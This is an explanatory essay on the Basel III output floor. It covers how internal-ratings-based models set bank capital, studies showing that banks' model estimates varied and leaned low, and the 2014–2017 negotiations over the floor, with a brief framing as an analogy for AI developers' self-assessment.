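# How banks defended their internal risk models against the Basel III output floor, and what this suggests about withdrawing self-assessment from AI developers

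## How does a bank's own risk model set its capital, and what does the output floor change?

The output floor is an international banking rule that limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors that sets global bank standards, agreed the floor in December 2017 as the last big piece of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee had given banks permission to use their own models in the 2000s, and the floor leaves that permission in place.

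The floor remained in dispute after the agreement. By 2026, the European Commission was asking whether to revise it, and US regulators had proposed a framework without one, as Arnal and Lannoo describe in *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), a paper that defends the floor. The dispute matters outside banking because it concerns self-assessment, in which a regulated firm measures its own risk and the result determines what the rules require of it. A government that let AI developers judge the danger of their own systems, and later wanted to stop doing so, would face a broadly similar task. How similar depends on how self-assessment works in each field, which in banking starts with capital.

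### Capital and risk-weighted assets

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back, mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. When loans go bad, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors and other creditors lose money only after the capital runs out. A bank lends out its capital like the rest of its funds rather than setting it aside as cash.

More capital makes a bank safer, but *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) says that banks have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold, because holding less frees resources for profitable investments. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

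Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets (RWA) rather than its total assets, because a loan to a struggling restaurant is riskier than a government bond. To calculate RWA, the bank multiplies each asset by a percentage called a risk weight, so a €100 loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as €50. It then adds up the results, along with further amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud. The bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its RWA.

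The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimum ratios of 4.5 percent for common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), 6 percent for common equity plus certain other loss-absorbing securities, and 8 percent for capital of all kinds. The Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* adds a buffer of 2.5 percent in common equity for all banks, and some banks face further buffers. The arithmetic below uses only the 8 percent minimum.

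A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding capital or by reducing the denominator, its risk-weighted assets. The denominator falls when the bank sells risky loans, or when the loans it keeps are given lower risk weights. Lower risk weights raise the ratio even if the bank's capital and loans stay the same, so whoever determines the weights has a good deal of power over how safe the bank looks.

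### Two ways to find a risk weight

Under the standardised approach, the rulebook sets the weight for each type of exposure, and a bank uses a few facts to look it up. For a loan to a company, the main fact may be the company's rating from an outside agency. The Basel Committee's Basel II text set weights of 20 percent for the best-rated companies, 150 percent for the worst-rated and 100 percent for those with no rating. For an ordinary home loan, the fact is the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan as a share of the house's value. The current chapter on this approach (Basel Committee, 2025) sets weights from 20 percent for a loan of at most half the house's value to 70 percent for a loan larger than the house's value.

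The alternative is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Here a bank uses its own estimates, with its supervisor's approval. It estimates up to three quantities for each loan or pool of similar loans:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank then fails to recover;
- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower owes at that point.

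For loans to companies, the approach has two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and supervisors supply the other two numbers. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all three. Loans to households have no foundation version, as Arnal and Lannoo note, so a bank that uses IRB for mortgages estimates all three itself.

A bank feeds its own risk estimates into a formula written by the Basel Committee, which gives the capital requirement. This leaves the bank less freedom than the term "internal model" can suggest, because it does not simulate its whole loan book and report how much capital it thinks it needs. The bank does control the inputs, however, and for a mortgage these largely determine the requirement.

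### The formula, with a mortgage

For a home loan that is not in default, the Basel Committee gives this formula (here with the terms slightly rearranged):

K = LGD × N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − PD × LGD

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan, and R is a correlation, fixed at 0.15 for mortgages. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse.

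Because a PD describes an average year and capital is meant to cover a terrible one, the formula converts the bank's average PD into the default rate to expect in a very bad economy, and requires capital for the difference. The underlying theory assumes that a borrower defaults when the value of what they own falls below what they owe, and that a single common factor, roughly the state of the economy, moves the value of all borrowers' assets up or down together.

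For a mortgage with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 20 percent, G(PD) is −2.33. On a bell curve, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the middle, and that point is the borrower's default threshold. G(0.999) is 3.09, which represents an economic shock so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The correlation determines how much of that shock reaches the borrower. Combining these three values moves the threshold from −2.33 to about −1.23, which N converts back into a probability of 11.0 percent. So in a one-in-a-thousand year, about 11 in every 100 such borrowers would default, instead of the usual one.

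The last term of the formula subtracts ordinary losses, which a bank is supposed to cover through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside, leaving 10.0 percent. Multiplying that by the LGD of one fifth gives K, which is 2.0 percent of the loan. Multiplying K by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8 percent, converts the capital requirement into a risk weight of 25.1 percent.

If the bank's model instead gives a PD of 0.5 percent and nothing else changes, the default rate in the terrible year falls to 6.7 percent, K falls to 1.25 percent and the risk weight falls to 15.6 percent. Both results agree with the Committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, once its figures for an LGD of 45 percent are scaled down to an LGD of 20 percent.

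The standardised weight for comparison is 30 percent, the figure for a loan of between 60 and 80 percent of the value of the house. For a loan of €200,000 on a house worth €280,000, the three methods give, in round numbers:

| Method | Risk weight | RWA | Capital at 8 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standardised approach | 30% | €60,000 | €4,800 |
| IRB, PD of 1 percent | 25.1% | €50,100 | €4,000 |
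| IRB, PD of 0.5 percent | 15.6% | €31,200 | €2,500 |

(Countries may instead split the loan, with a weight of 20 percent on the part up to 55 percent of the house's value and, for an individual borrower, 75 percent on the rest. For this loan that comes to about 33 percent, so the choice makes little difference here.)

A difference of half a percentage point in the estimated probability of default changes the capital for this loan by well over a third. That difference is hard to detect in data. Among 1,000 such borrowers, it means ten defaults in an average year instead of five. Because defaults cluster in recessions, several years with few defaults would fit either estimate, and a bank could choose the lower one in good faith.

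The LGD affects capital even more directly, because the risk weight is proportional to it, so halving the LGD halves the capital. It is also harder to estimate, since the formula needs the loss rate in a downturn, when houses sell for less. The Basel Committee considered a fixed function that would convert a bank's average LGD into a downturn LGD, as the formula does for PDs. It explained that it decided against this because banks' methods in this area were still evolving, and it left the downturn estimate to the banks under supervisory standards.

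Basel II did have an input floor, which barred banks from entering a PD below 0.03 percent for a household loan. But even at that minimum, with an LGD of 20 percent, the risk weight is only 1.8 percent, and the bank needs less than €300 of capital for the €200,000 mortgage.

The formula for company loans is similar, but it uses a different correlation and adjusts for the length of the loan. Here too, the two approaches can produce very different weights. Under Basel II, an unrated company had a standardised weight of 100 percent, while the Committee's illustrative IRB weight for a larger company is 49.5 percent at a PD of 0.25 percent and an LGD of 45 percent.

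The Basel Committee sets the parts of the formula that banks do not control. It chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates, but a margin that is the same for every bank can do little about errors that differ from bank to bank. The correlations for household loans, including the constant of 0.15, rest partly on banks' numbers, because the Committee worked backwards to them from loss data that supervisors held and from the figures that large international banks had produced for their own internal capital planning.

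### Why Basel II allowed it

The first international capital agreement, the Basel Accord of 1988 (Basel I), had only a handful of broad risk weights. Banks first won the right to use their own models in 1996, for the Basel Committee's new capital requirement on market risk, the risk of losses on traded securities, currencies and commodities. In June 1999 the Committee proposed replacing the 1988 accord, and in June 2004 it released *Basel II* (2004), which let banks use their own models for credit risk too, through the IRB approach.

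The case for letting banks use their own models was reasonable. A bank that knows its borrowers can often measure risk more finely than a table with six columns, and a safe mortgage book arguably deserves a lower requirement than a risky one. Arnal and Lannoo, who want to keep the floor, grant both points and add that the approach gave banks a reason to build and maintain proper systems for measuring risk. The Committee's stated aim, in *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (2004), was to keep the total amount of capital in the system roughly the same while giving banks incentives to adopt the more advanced approaches. It is hard to see what those incentives could be other than a lower requirement for the banks that adopted them. So when a bank with approved models reported lower RWA than another bank, this was not in itself a sign of abuse, because lower RWA was, up to a point, an intended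 result of the policy.

The Committee did not entirely trust the new estimates, so it attached a floor to them, as it later did with the output floor. A bank had to compare its requirement under the new approach with a percentage of what Basel I would have required. If that percentage of the Basel I requirement was larger, the bank multiplied the difference by 12.5 and added the result to its risk-weighted assets. The percentage was 95 for banks that started with the foundation version in 2007, then 90 in 2008 and 80 in 2009 for banks on either version.

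The older 80 percent floor was a weaker rule than the 72.5 percent output floor because it was transitional, and the two percentages apply to different things. The Basel Committee said it was prepared to keep the older floor beyond 2009 if problems emerged. It also conceded that a floor tied to the 1988 accord would become steadily less practical, since banks would have to keep calculating their requirements under rules that were otherwise no longer used. After the transitional period, it wanted supervisors to have the flexibility to design floors for individual banks.

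### What the output floor does

The floor of 2017 solves the problem of the obsolete yardstick by using the current standardised approaches instead:

RWA = max(modelled RWA, 72.5% × standardised RWA)

"Modelled RWA" is shorthand here. It means the total that a bank gets from all the methods it normally uses, some of which may not be models at all. The second figure is what the same bank would get if it used only the standardised approaches. Whichever result is larger becomes the denominator of the capital ratio. The Basel Committee illustrates this with an imaginary bank:

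| | Modelled RWA | Standardised RWA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Loans, class C (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5. This is more than the 76 from the bank's models, so the bank must use 101.5. At a minimum ratio of 8 percent it needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 under its models alone and 11.2 under the standardised approaches in full. The bank still gains from its models, but they can save it at most 27.5 percent of the standardised requirement, as the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) explains.

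The 72.5 percent figure affects only the denominator of the capital ratio, and the ordinary minimums and buffers then apply to the result. It does not require a bank to hold capital worth 72.5 percent of its assets. If the imaginary bank has capital of 10, its ratio is 13.2 percent on its models' figures and 9.9 percent after the floor. On the full standardised figures it would be 7.1 percent, which is below the minimum.

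The floor also applies to the bank's total rather than to each portfolio, which makes it milder than it may look. In class B, the bank's models have cut the standardised figure from 32 to 5, a reduction of 84 percent. If the 72.5 percent test applied to each line of the table separately, class A would rise to 58, class B to 23.2 and market risk to 2.9, and the total would be 108.1 instead of 101.5. The difference arises because the bank has no models for class C or operational risk and carries both at their full standardised amounts. The excess over 72.5 percent on those lines offsets some of the shortfall on the others. A bank with a varied business can therefore keep a very low weight on one kind of loan without reaching the floor, while a specialised lender with the same loans and models might reach it.

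For a bank that held only mortgages like the one above, the floor would be 72.5 percent of the standardised risk weight of 30 percent, or 21.75 percent (leaving operational risk aside). If all the mortgages had a PD of 1 percent, the bank's risk weight would stay at 25.1 percent, because that is already above the floor. If they all had a PD of 0.5 percent, the floor would raise the risk weight from 15.6 to 21.75 percent, and the capital per loan from €2,500 to about €3,500.

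Once a bank's modelled RWA is below the floor, its models stop affecting its total requirement. Suppose the imaginary bank revised its estimates and brought its modelled RWA down from 76 to 60. Its requirement would stay at 101.5, as it would if the bank became more cautious and the 76 rose to 95. So the floor removes the reward for deliberately understating risk, but also the reward for finding out that a borrower really is safer than the rulebook assumes. I don't think a rule like this can remove the first without removing the second.

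The stated purpose of the floor is to reduce excessive differences in RWA between banks and make their capital ratios easier to compare. Studies after the crisis had found differences that the riskiness of the loans did not explain. Negotiators eventually set the floor at 72.5%, but for this purpose the calculation may matter nearly as much as the limit. A bank with approved models now has to calculate its RWA a second time under the standardised approaches, and the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) requires it to publish the result. Investors can then see how far the bank's models have lowered its requirement, even if the bank is well clear of the floor.

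### Other limits, and who makes the rules

Two other tools partly serve the same purpose as the output floor. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without any risk weights, so a bank cannot improve it by estimating that its borrowers are less risky. Under Pillar 2 of the Basel framework, a supervisor reviews individual banks and can demand more capital for risks that the general formulas miss, such as a concentration of loans in one industry.

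Neither Pillar 2 nor the leverage ratio is a simple substitute for the floor. Pillar 2 depends on each supervisor's judgement. The leverage ratio treats safe and risky assets alike, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that leverage requirements in the United States increasingly require more capital than the risk-weighted ones do. Some critics there object that capital requirements then no longer reflect risk. The output floor tracks risk more closely than the leverage ratio but less closely than a bank's own model, because the standardised weights distinguish between kinds of loan more crudely than a model can.

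These rules do not bind banks just because the Basel Committee has agreed on them, since its charter states that it has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. The Committee relies on its members' commitment to carry out what they have agreed. According to its *Policy development and implementation review*, it takes decisions by consensus and seeks endorsement for the major ones from its oversight body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS). GHOS, which consists of the central bank governors and heads of supervision from the Committee's member countries, endorsed the floor in December 2017.

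National legislators and regulators write the binding text, or in the EU, the Union's legislators do. CRR3, the EU regulation that implements the final Basel III standards, uses Basel's formula, with a percentage that rises in steps until 2030. Each country can therefore debate a rule again after its central bank and supervisors have accepted it.

The Basel standards are also minimums, so a country may set stricter rules. Governments have never had to allow internal models, and the Basel Committee confirms that a jurisdiction complies fully with the Basel framework if it puts only the standardised approaches into law.

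## What evidence showed that banks' models understated or misjudged risk?

The evidence against internal models supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that banks' models disagree about the same risk, which is called dispersion. The second is that banks' estimates lean low, because a low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold. This is called bias. If one bank gives a company a probability of default of 0.5 percent and another gives it 1 percent, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which, or why. If every bank gave that company 0.5 percent when the true figure was 1 percent, there would be no dispersion, but every bank would hold too little capital.

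The output floor is officially meant to reduce dispersion in banks' model results, but it only raises low results, which makes most sense if the models tend to understate risk. The case for the floor therefore depends a good deal on evidence of that bias, which is harder to collect than evidence of dispersion.

### How far the models disagreed

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and found that average risk weights varied widely between them. The banking book contains the assets a bank means to hold rather than trade, mostly loans. The Committee traced most of the variation to differences in what the banks owned, since a bank with mostly government bonds should have lower risk weights than one with mostly company loans. But a material part came from differences in how banks built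 their models and how supervisors treated them.

To isolate that part, the Committee had 32 large international banks rate the same hypothetical portfolio of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others. But they gave the same borrower different PDs and LGDs, and the capital requirement depends on those values.

The Committee then calculated how much this would change a capital ratio of 10 percent based on typical risk weights. Using their own weights, 22 of the 32 banks would report a ratio within one percentage point of that figure, but the outliers would report as much as 12 percent or as little as 8. For a bank with capital of 10 and RWA of 100, this means the same assets would produce RWA of about 83 at one extreme and 125 at the other.

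Individual risk weights varied far more between banks than overall capital ratios did. *Variability in risk-weighted assets* (Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues, 2020) cites several such exercises in which the banks with the highest and lowest risk weights differed by more than 600 percent for identical company exposures, and by more than 300 percent for exposures to banks. Overall, though, banks in the 2013 study agreed most closely on companies and least on governments. The Committee thought a lack of data might be partly to blame. Governments and banks rarely default, so there is little data for estimating their risk, especially loss given default (LGD).

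The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared banks' estimates with what later happened, which tests accuracy in a way that comparing banks with one another cannot. It used data from 35 banks on loans to households and small businesses. Averaged across the banks, estimated probabilities of default (PD) were reasonably close to actual default rates. The match was weaker for loss given default (LGD), and individual banks' estimates matched outcomes much less consistently than the average did. The report also examined estimates of exposure at default (EAD) at 37 banks. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks used data on one type of asset to justify estimates for an unrelated type. These EAD findings show poor modelling, but they don't show that the errors favoured the banks.

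Syndicated loans allow a cleaner comparison, because several banks fund one loan and share its income and losses in proportion. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, used a Federal Reserve survey from May 2011, in which nine large US banks reported the PDs and LGDs they assigned to such loans. The survey included estimates from at least two banks for 659 loans. The median gap between two banks' PDs for the same loan was 0.17 percentage points, nearly half the median PD of 0.36 percent. In more than a tenth of the pairs, the gap was over one percentage point.

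However, few of the nine banks were consistently high or low on probability of default (PD), whereas most were consistently above or below the median bank on loss given default (LGD). One bank was 12.8 percentage points below the median and another was 17.4 points above. With a median LGD of about 41 percent, their estimates would be roughly 28 and 58 percent. Since the capital requirement is proportional to LGD, the second bank would need about twice as much capital as the first for the same loans.

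None of the nine banks could yet use these estimates to set its capital, because they were in or approaching a trial period during which the old Basel I rules still applied. The banks knew the estimates would probably count later, so they had some incentive to estimate low. But the twofold gap appeared before a low LGD had reduced any bank's required capital, which is a reason not to conclude from the gap alone that banks chose low estimates strategically.

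Modelled risk weights for mortgages also varied widely, even within one country. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reported an average modelled risk weight of just under 10 percent for UK mortgages, down from about 13 percent in 2014. The PRA's *Consultation Paper CP14/20* gave a range across firms of about 4 to 17 percent. At the 8 percent minimum, a £200,000 mortgage would need £640 of capital at the lowest of these risk weights and £2,720 at the highest. The firms' loans differed, but the PRA pointed to differences between models even for loans with similar loan-to-value ratios.

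### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Testing a bank's model for bias requires some independent idea of what its estimates should have been. Bastos e Santos and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Mariathasan and Merrouche that found that banks' risk weights fell once they started using their own models. That fall alone doesn't show bias, because lower weights were an intended result of Basel II.

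*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses evidence from Germany's introduction of Basel II. (The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2022, but the figures below are from the 2021 working paper.) Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 applied to use the IRB approach from 2007. These banks could not move all their loans to it at once, because the supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio separately. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor could not examine every model at the same time.

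For several years, the same bank held some loans whose estimated probabilities of default (PDs) determined its capital requirement and others whose PDs did not. It reported PDs for both to the Bundesbank, the German central bank. The loans whose model was still awaiting approval serve as the comparison group. Understating their risk would not have lowered the bank's capital requirement, and the supervisor was using their PDs to judge the model.

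The data cover company loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, with about 66,000 lending relationships in the first year. All of the loans in this comparison came from the 45 banks:

| | Loans awaiting approval | Loans under IRB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight under the IRB formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
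| Average loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks reported the IRB loans as safer than the loans awaiting approval, but the IRB loans defaulted more often. Their average estimated probability of default (PD) was below the actual default rate in each of the five years. The recession does not seem to fully explain this shortfall, which continued through the recovery. The German economy was shrinking until early 2009, and a recession can make even an honest forecast look too low because models are fitted to past data. But the loans awaiting approval went through the same recession at the same banks, and their PDs matched actual defaults in 2008 and slightly exceeded them afterwards.

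The interest rates are awkward for the banks too. They charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that the lenders knew about the risk even though the PDs did not reflect it. (Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so only for a much smaller sample.)

These averages compare different borrowers, and the IRB borrowers may have been unusual in some way. A second comparison therefore used companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year, with one loan already under IRB and the other still waiting to move to it. German loan contracts usually provide that a company in default on one loan is in default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability. The PDs for the IRB loans were 22 to 29 percent lower. For a borrower with the median PD of 0.38 percent, that reduces the capital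 requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The result held with controls for differences between banks in each year, so a few generally optimistic banks cannot explain it.

The comparison cannot fully remove the effect of banks choosing which portfolios to move first. They had to start with models that performed well and had enough data. Behn and colleagues found that the IRB models were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers than the models for portfolios still waiting to move, and one would expect better models to get the level of risk right as well. But a bank might also have put forward the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. The researchers think the supervisor's checks made this difficult, and they treat it as another route to the same outcome rather than a flaw in the study. That is reasonable when measuring the amount of capital in the system,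 but selecting portfolios this way is different from shading an estimate, and a supervisor would have to look for it in a different place.

The researchers avoided the selection problem by looking only at loans already under IRB and testing whether PDs were lowest where a low PD was most valuable to the bank. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. So did banks whose loans made up more of their balance sheet. The mismatch between capital requirements and actual losses was also much larger in the advanced version of IRB, where banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. There is no particular reason to expect honest errors to follow this pattern.

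When an existing borrower's loan moved from one approach to the other, its PD did not change significantly, which suggests that banks did not go through their existing loans lowering PDs. The larger errors were in loans granted after the reform. PDs on IRB loans from the 12 months after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs on IRB loans from the 12 months before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. PD models can include judgements about, for example, the quality of a company's management, and a bank has less reason to record its doubts when doing so raises its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not about outright fraud.

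Behn and colleagues calculate that required capital for the banks' IRB loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76 percent, if the banks had used actual default rates instead of their reported PDs. This figure needs care because the period included a deep recession, whereas a PD is supposed to describe an average year. It also includes all errors, even honest mistakes. The 12.5 to 17.5 percent from the comparison of loans to the same company is several times smaller, and is a better guide to how much the incentive itself lowered requirements.

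### Banks that shared a loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for bias in US banks' risk estimates without using data on defaults. Their data came from a programme through which US regulators monitor large syndicated loans. Fifteen very large banks reported their estimates every quarter between 2010 and 2013, for nearly 15,000 loans. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was above or below the median of the banks' estimates.

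Some banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were consistently below the median, and these banks tended to have the least capital relative to their risk-weighted assets (RWA). The PDs of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the RWA for a typical loan by a third.

The link between low capital and low PDs remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. This comparison removes lasting differences in temperament, which could lead a bold bank to hold little capital and judge its borrowers optimistically without any thought of its regulator. The link was stronger for private companies, where outsiders find an estimate harder to check, and for loans that took up more of the bank's portfolio.

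They then looked at interest rates, using only the banks that led the syndicates and had the most say over pricing. If low-capital banks sincerely believed their PDs, those PDs should have explained the rates they charged about as well as PDs did at other banks, but they explained less. As in Germany, the banks seem to have known more about their borrowers than they put into the numbers for the regulator.

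Plosser and Santos found that banks reporting low PDs had lower capital ratios. Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, because reporting low PDs reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets and so raises its capital ratio. It is harder to rule out that a third factor changed both a bank's capital and its models. In the years after the crisis, for example, a bank under pressure from its supervisor might have raised capital and made its estimates more cautious in the same year. Comparing the same bank over time would not distinguish this from strategic reporting.

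The benchmark also limits what the study can show. On average, only 2.4 of the fifteen banks reported on any one loan, so the median is usually based on two or three estimates. If all of them were too low, the median would be too low. The study gives evidence that low-capital banks tended to estimate lower risk than their peers, but only a comparison with defaults, like the German one, can show that banks as a group understated risk. Some of the banks were also still in the trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

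The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. The formula that turns a PD into a risk weight is steep for safe borrowers and flatter for risky ones. Behn and colleagues expected the most understatement for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital, and they found it. Plosser and Santos expected more bias for risky borrowers, where it takes a larger cut to save the same capital, and they found that. The conflict may be partly due to units, because the German study measured proportional differences in PD, and a cut of half a percentage point is proportionally much larger for a safe company than for a risky one. But if the same incentive can predict either pattern, finding one of them is weak evidence that banks acted on that incentive. The link with bank capital, which both studies found, is better evidence.

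A third study found that link in a much larger group of countries. Bastos e Santos and colleagues, then at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, studied 76 large banks in 21 countries from 2001 to 2016. They used market prices to estimate the RWA that investors seemed to attribute to each bank, and divided it by the RWA the bank reported. The median ratio was 1.93, so investors behaved as if the banks carried nearly twice as much risk as they reported. That figure depends on modelling assumptions, including an LGD of 45 percent, and a bank's share price reflects much besides its loans. The differences between banks are more informative. The ratio was higher for banks that were short of capital, which the researchers take as a sign of gaming, and for banks with more derivatives and other assets that outsiders find hard to value.

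In a 2012 Barclays survey, the vast majority of 130 stock market investors did not trust banks' risk-weighted assets. Investors who cannot tell whether a low number is honest or strategic may discount it either way, which would hurt careful banks too. Banks with higher ratios paid more for their funding.

### Explanations other than strategy

The evidence for bias is mostly about loans to companies. The Basel Committee found in 2016 that average PDs for households and small businesses were reasonably in line with defaults, so it would be a mistake to apply the German result to mortgages without further evidence. Low risk weights on mortgages can be justified, because a bank loses little on a default if the house is worth much more than the loan. A risk-sensitive rule is supposed to reflect this, and the *Fourth interim report on the consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2014), from the EU's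 banking agency, the EBA, identified the loan-to-value ratio, updated for changes in house prices, as the factor with the most influence on differences in risk weights.

Losses after a default also depend on the law. A bank's LGD should be lower where courts let it take over and sell a house quickly than where the process takes years, so two accurate models will produce different estimates for similar borrowers. This may explain a good part of the spread between countries, but it cannot explain why UK mortgage risk weights range from 4 to 17 percent under the same regulator.

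Banks can have legitimate reasons to expect different losses on the same loan. One may be better at recovering money from companies in trouble, for example. Firestone and Rezende found that banks with higher LGDs for a loan tended to hold smaller shares of it, so the LGDs probably reflected what the banks really expected to lose. High LGDs are less likely to have discouraged banks from holding more of a loan by raising their capital requirements, because these banks' requirements did not yet depend on their LGDs.

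Supervisors contributed to the spread as well. The Basel Committee's 2013 study attributed part of it to supervisory practice, and Bastos e Santos and colleagues found differences between countries that the characteristics of the banks did not explain. If one supervisor insists on cautious estimates and another does not, their banks will report different RWA for the same loans, even if neither group acts strategically. The output floor raises the total of a bank with a lenient supervisor just as it does for a bank that deliberately understated its PDs.

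The evidence is also old. The German data end in 2012 and the American data in 2013, so they cover banks' and supervisors' first years with a new system, during or just after a severe crisis. Supervisors have since examined many of these models, notably in the European Central Bank's review from 2016 to 2021 and the EBA's yearly benchmarking, so the bias may differ in size today. But a low estimate still benefited any bank whose total requirement depended on its models.

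## How did the proposals of 2014 to 2016 become the compromise of December 2017?

The Basel Committee first proposed the output floor in December 2014 and expected to settle it within a year, but took three years to agree on it. In that time the Committee dropped much of a parallel plan to stop banks from modelling certain kinds of loan. Its members at first argued about whether to have a floor at all, and later about a difference of five percentage points in where to set it.

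### What the Committee first proposed

In the first proposal, *Capital floors* (2014), the Basel Committee suggested replacing the transitional floor tied to Basel I with one based on the standardised approaches, which it was revising at the same time. The Committee wanted the new floor to limit the effect of errors in banks' models, make capital ratios easier to compare and keep the banking system's capital from falling below a certain level. The proposal did not set the floor's percentage. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS consults on capital floors* (2015), the Committee planned to publish the final standard, including the percentage, at the end of 2015.

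Some of those involved wanted to end IRB modelling altogether. *Global Regulatory* (2016), a briefing from the accounting firm EY, describes opposing camps on this question and a shift back, by early 2016, towards keeping the models with limits on some of them.

The Committee published those limits on 24 March 2016. It argued that banks could not estimate the risk of some borrowers reliably enough to base capital on the result. Management Solutions' *Consultative Document on reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) gives the details:

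- Banks would have to use the standardised approach for shareholdings, for loans to banks and other financial institutions, and for loans to companies in groups with assets above €50 billion.
- For other companies in groups with annual revenue above €200 million, banks would lose the advanced version of IRB but keep the foundation version.
- Banks could no longer use their own estimates for specialised lending, which finances a single project or asset, such as a power station or a ship, and relies on its income for repayment. They would use the standardised approach or sort the loans into categories whose weights supervisors set.
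- The remaining models would face input floors, including a minimum PD of 0.05 percent for most loans and a minimum LGD of 25 percent for unsecured company loans and 10 percent for mortgages.

In the same consultation, the Committee gave a range for the output floor for the first time, from 60 to 90 percent of standardised RWA. It was also considering separate floors for narrower groups of exposures. The Committee's imaginary bank, with modelled RWA of 76 and standardised RWA of 140, would have to use 84 at the bottom of the range and 126 at the top. At a minimum ratio of 8 percent, it would need capital of 6.72 or 10.08, compared with 6.08 under its models alone.

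The input floors were mild by comparison. For a mortgage with an LGD of 20 percent, raising the minimum PD from 0.03 to 0.05 percent lifts the lowest possible risk weight from 1.8 percent to about 2.8 percent, whereas the standardised weight may be 30 percent. This helps explain why the dispute came to centre on the output floor.

The Basel Committee (2016) also said that it aimed not to raise overall capital requirements significantly. That aim is compatible with a rule against dispersion, because higher requirements at some banks can offset lower ones at others. It is hard to reconcile with the evidence of bias, because if models understate risk at most banks, correcting them has to raise total capital. Opponents of the floor relied on this aim throughout the negotiation.

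Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chair and governor of Sweden's central bank, said the March proposals largely kept internal models. The law firm Debevoise, in *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016), expected banks outside the United States to bear a large share of any increase in capital.

The Committee lists more than 70 responses to *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), most of them from banks and their associations. Shipowners and groups from aviation and rail, whose industries depend on specialised lending, also responded. The few public bodies on the list were Denmark's business ministry and central bank, and Norway's supervisor and central bank. Finance Watch, a Brussels group founded as a counterweight to the financial lobby, responded too.

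### Opposition in Europe in 2016

The EU's finance ministers, meeting as the Ecofin Council, adopted conclusions on the reform on 12 July 2016 (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the Council Meeting*, 2016). They supported finishing it by the end of the year, wanted the rules to stay sensitive to risk, and noted that overall capital requirements should not rise significantly. The conclusions did not mention the output floor.

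A week earlier, the Council's *Draft Council Conclusions on finalizing the post crisis Basel reforms* (2016) had applied that last point only to the European banking sector. The adopted text refers to the banking sector in general and adds that the reform should not lead to significant differences for specific regions of the world. This sounds less self-interested, but it still protected Europe. It also set a harder test than the Committee's own, because a floor could leave the global average roughly unchanged and still raise requirements substantially in regions where banks relied heavily on models.

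Bank lobbies welcomed the conclusions the same day. The French Banking Federation (FBF), in *ECOFIN council's conclusions on "Basel IV"* (2016), called them a clear signal. (The industry called the package "Basel IV", implying that it went beyond completing Basel III.) The FBF also said that ministers wanted the limit on capital increases verified at European level, which went somewhat further than the text they adopted. Tim Adams (2016), head of the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, praised the ministers for insisting on a risk-based framework.

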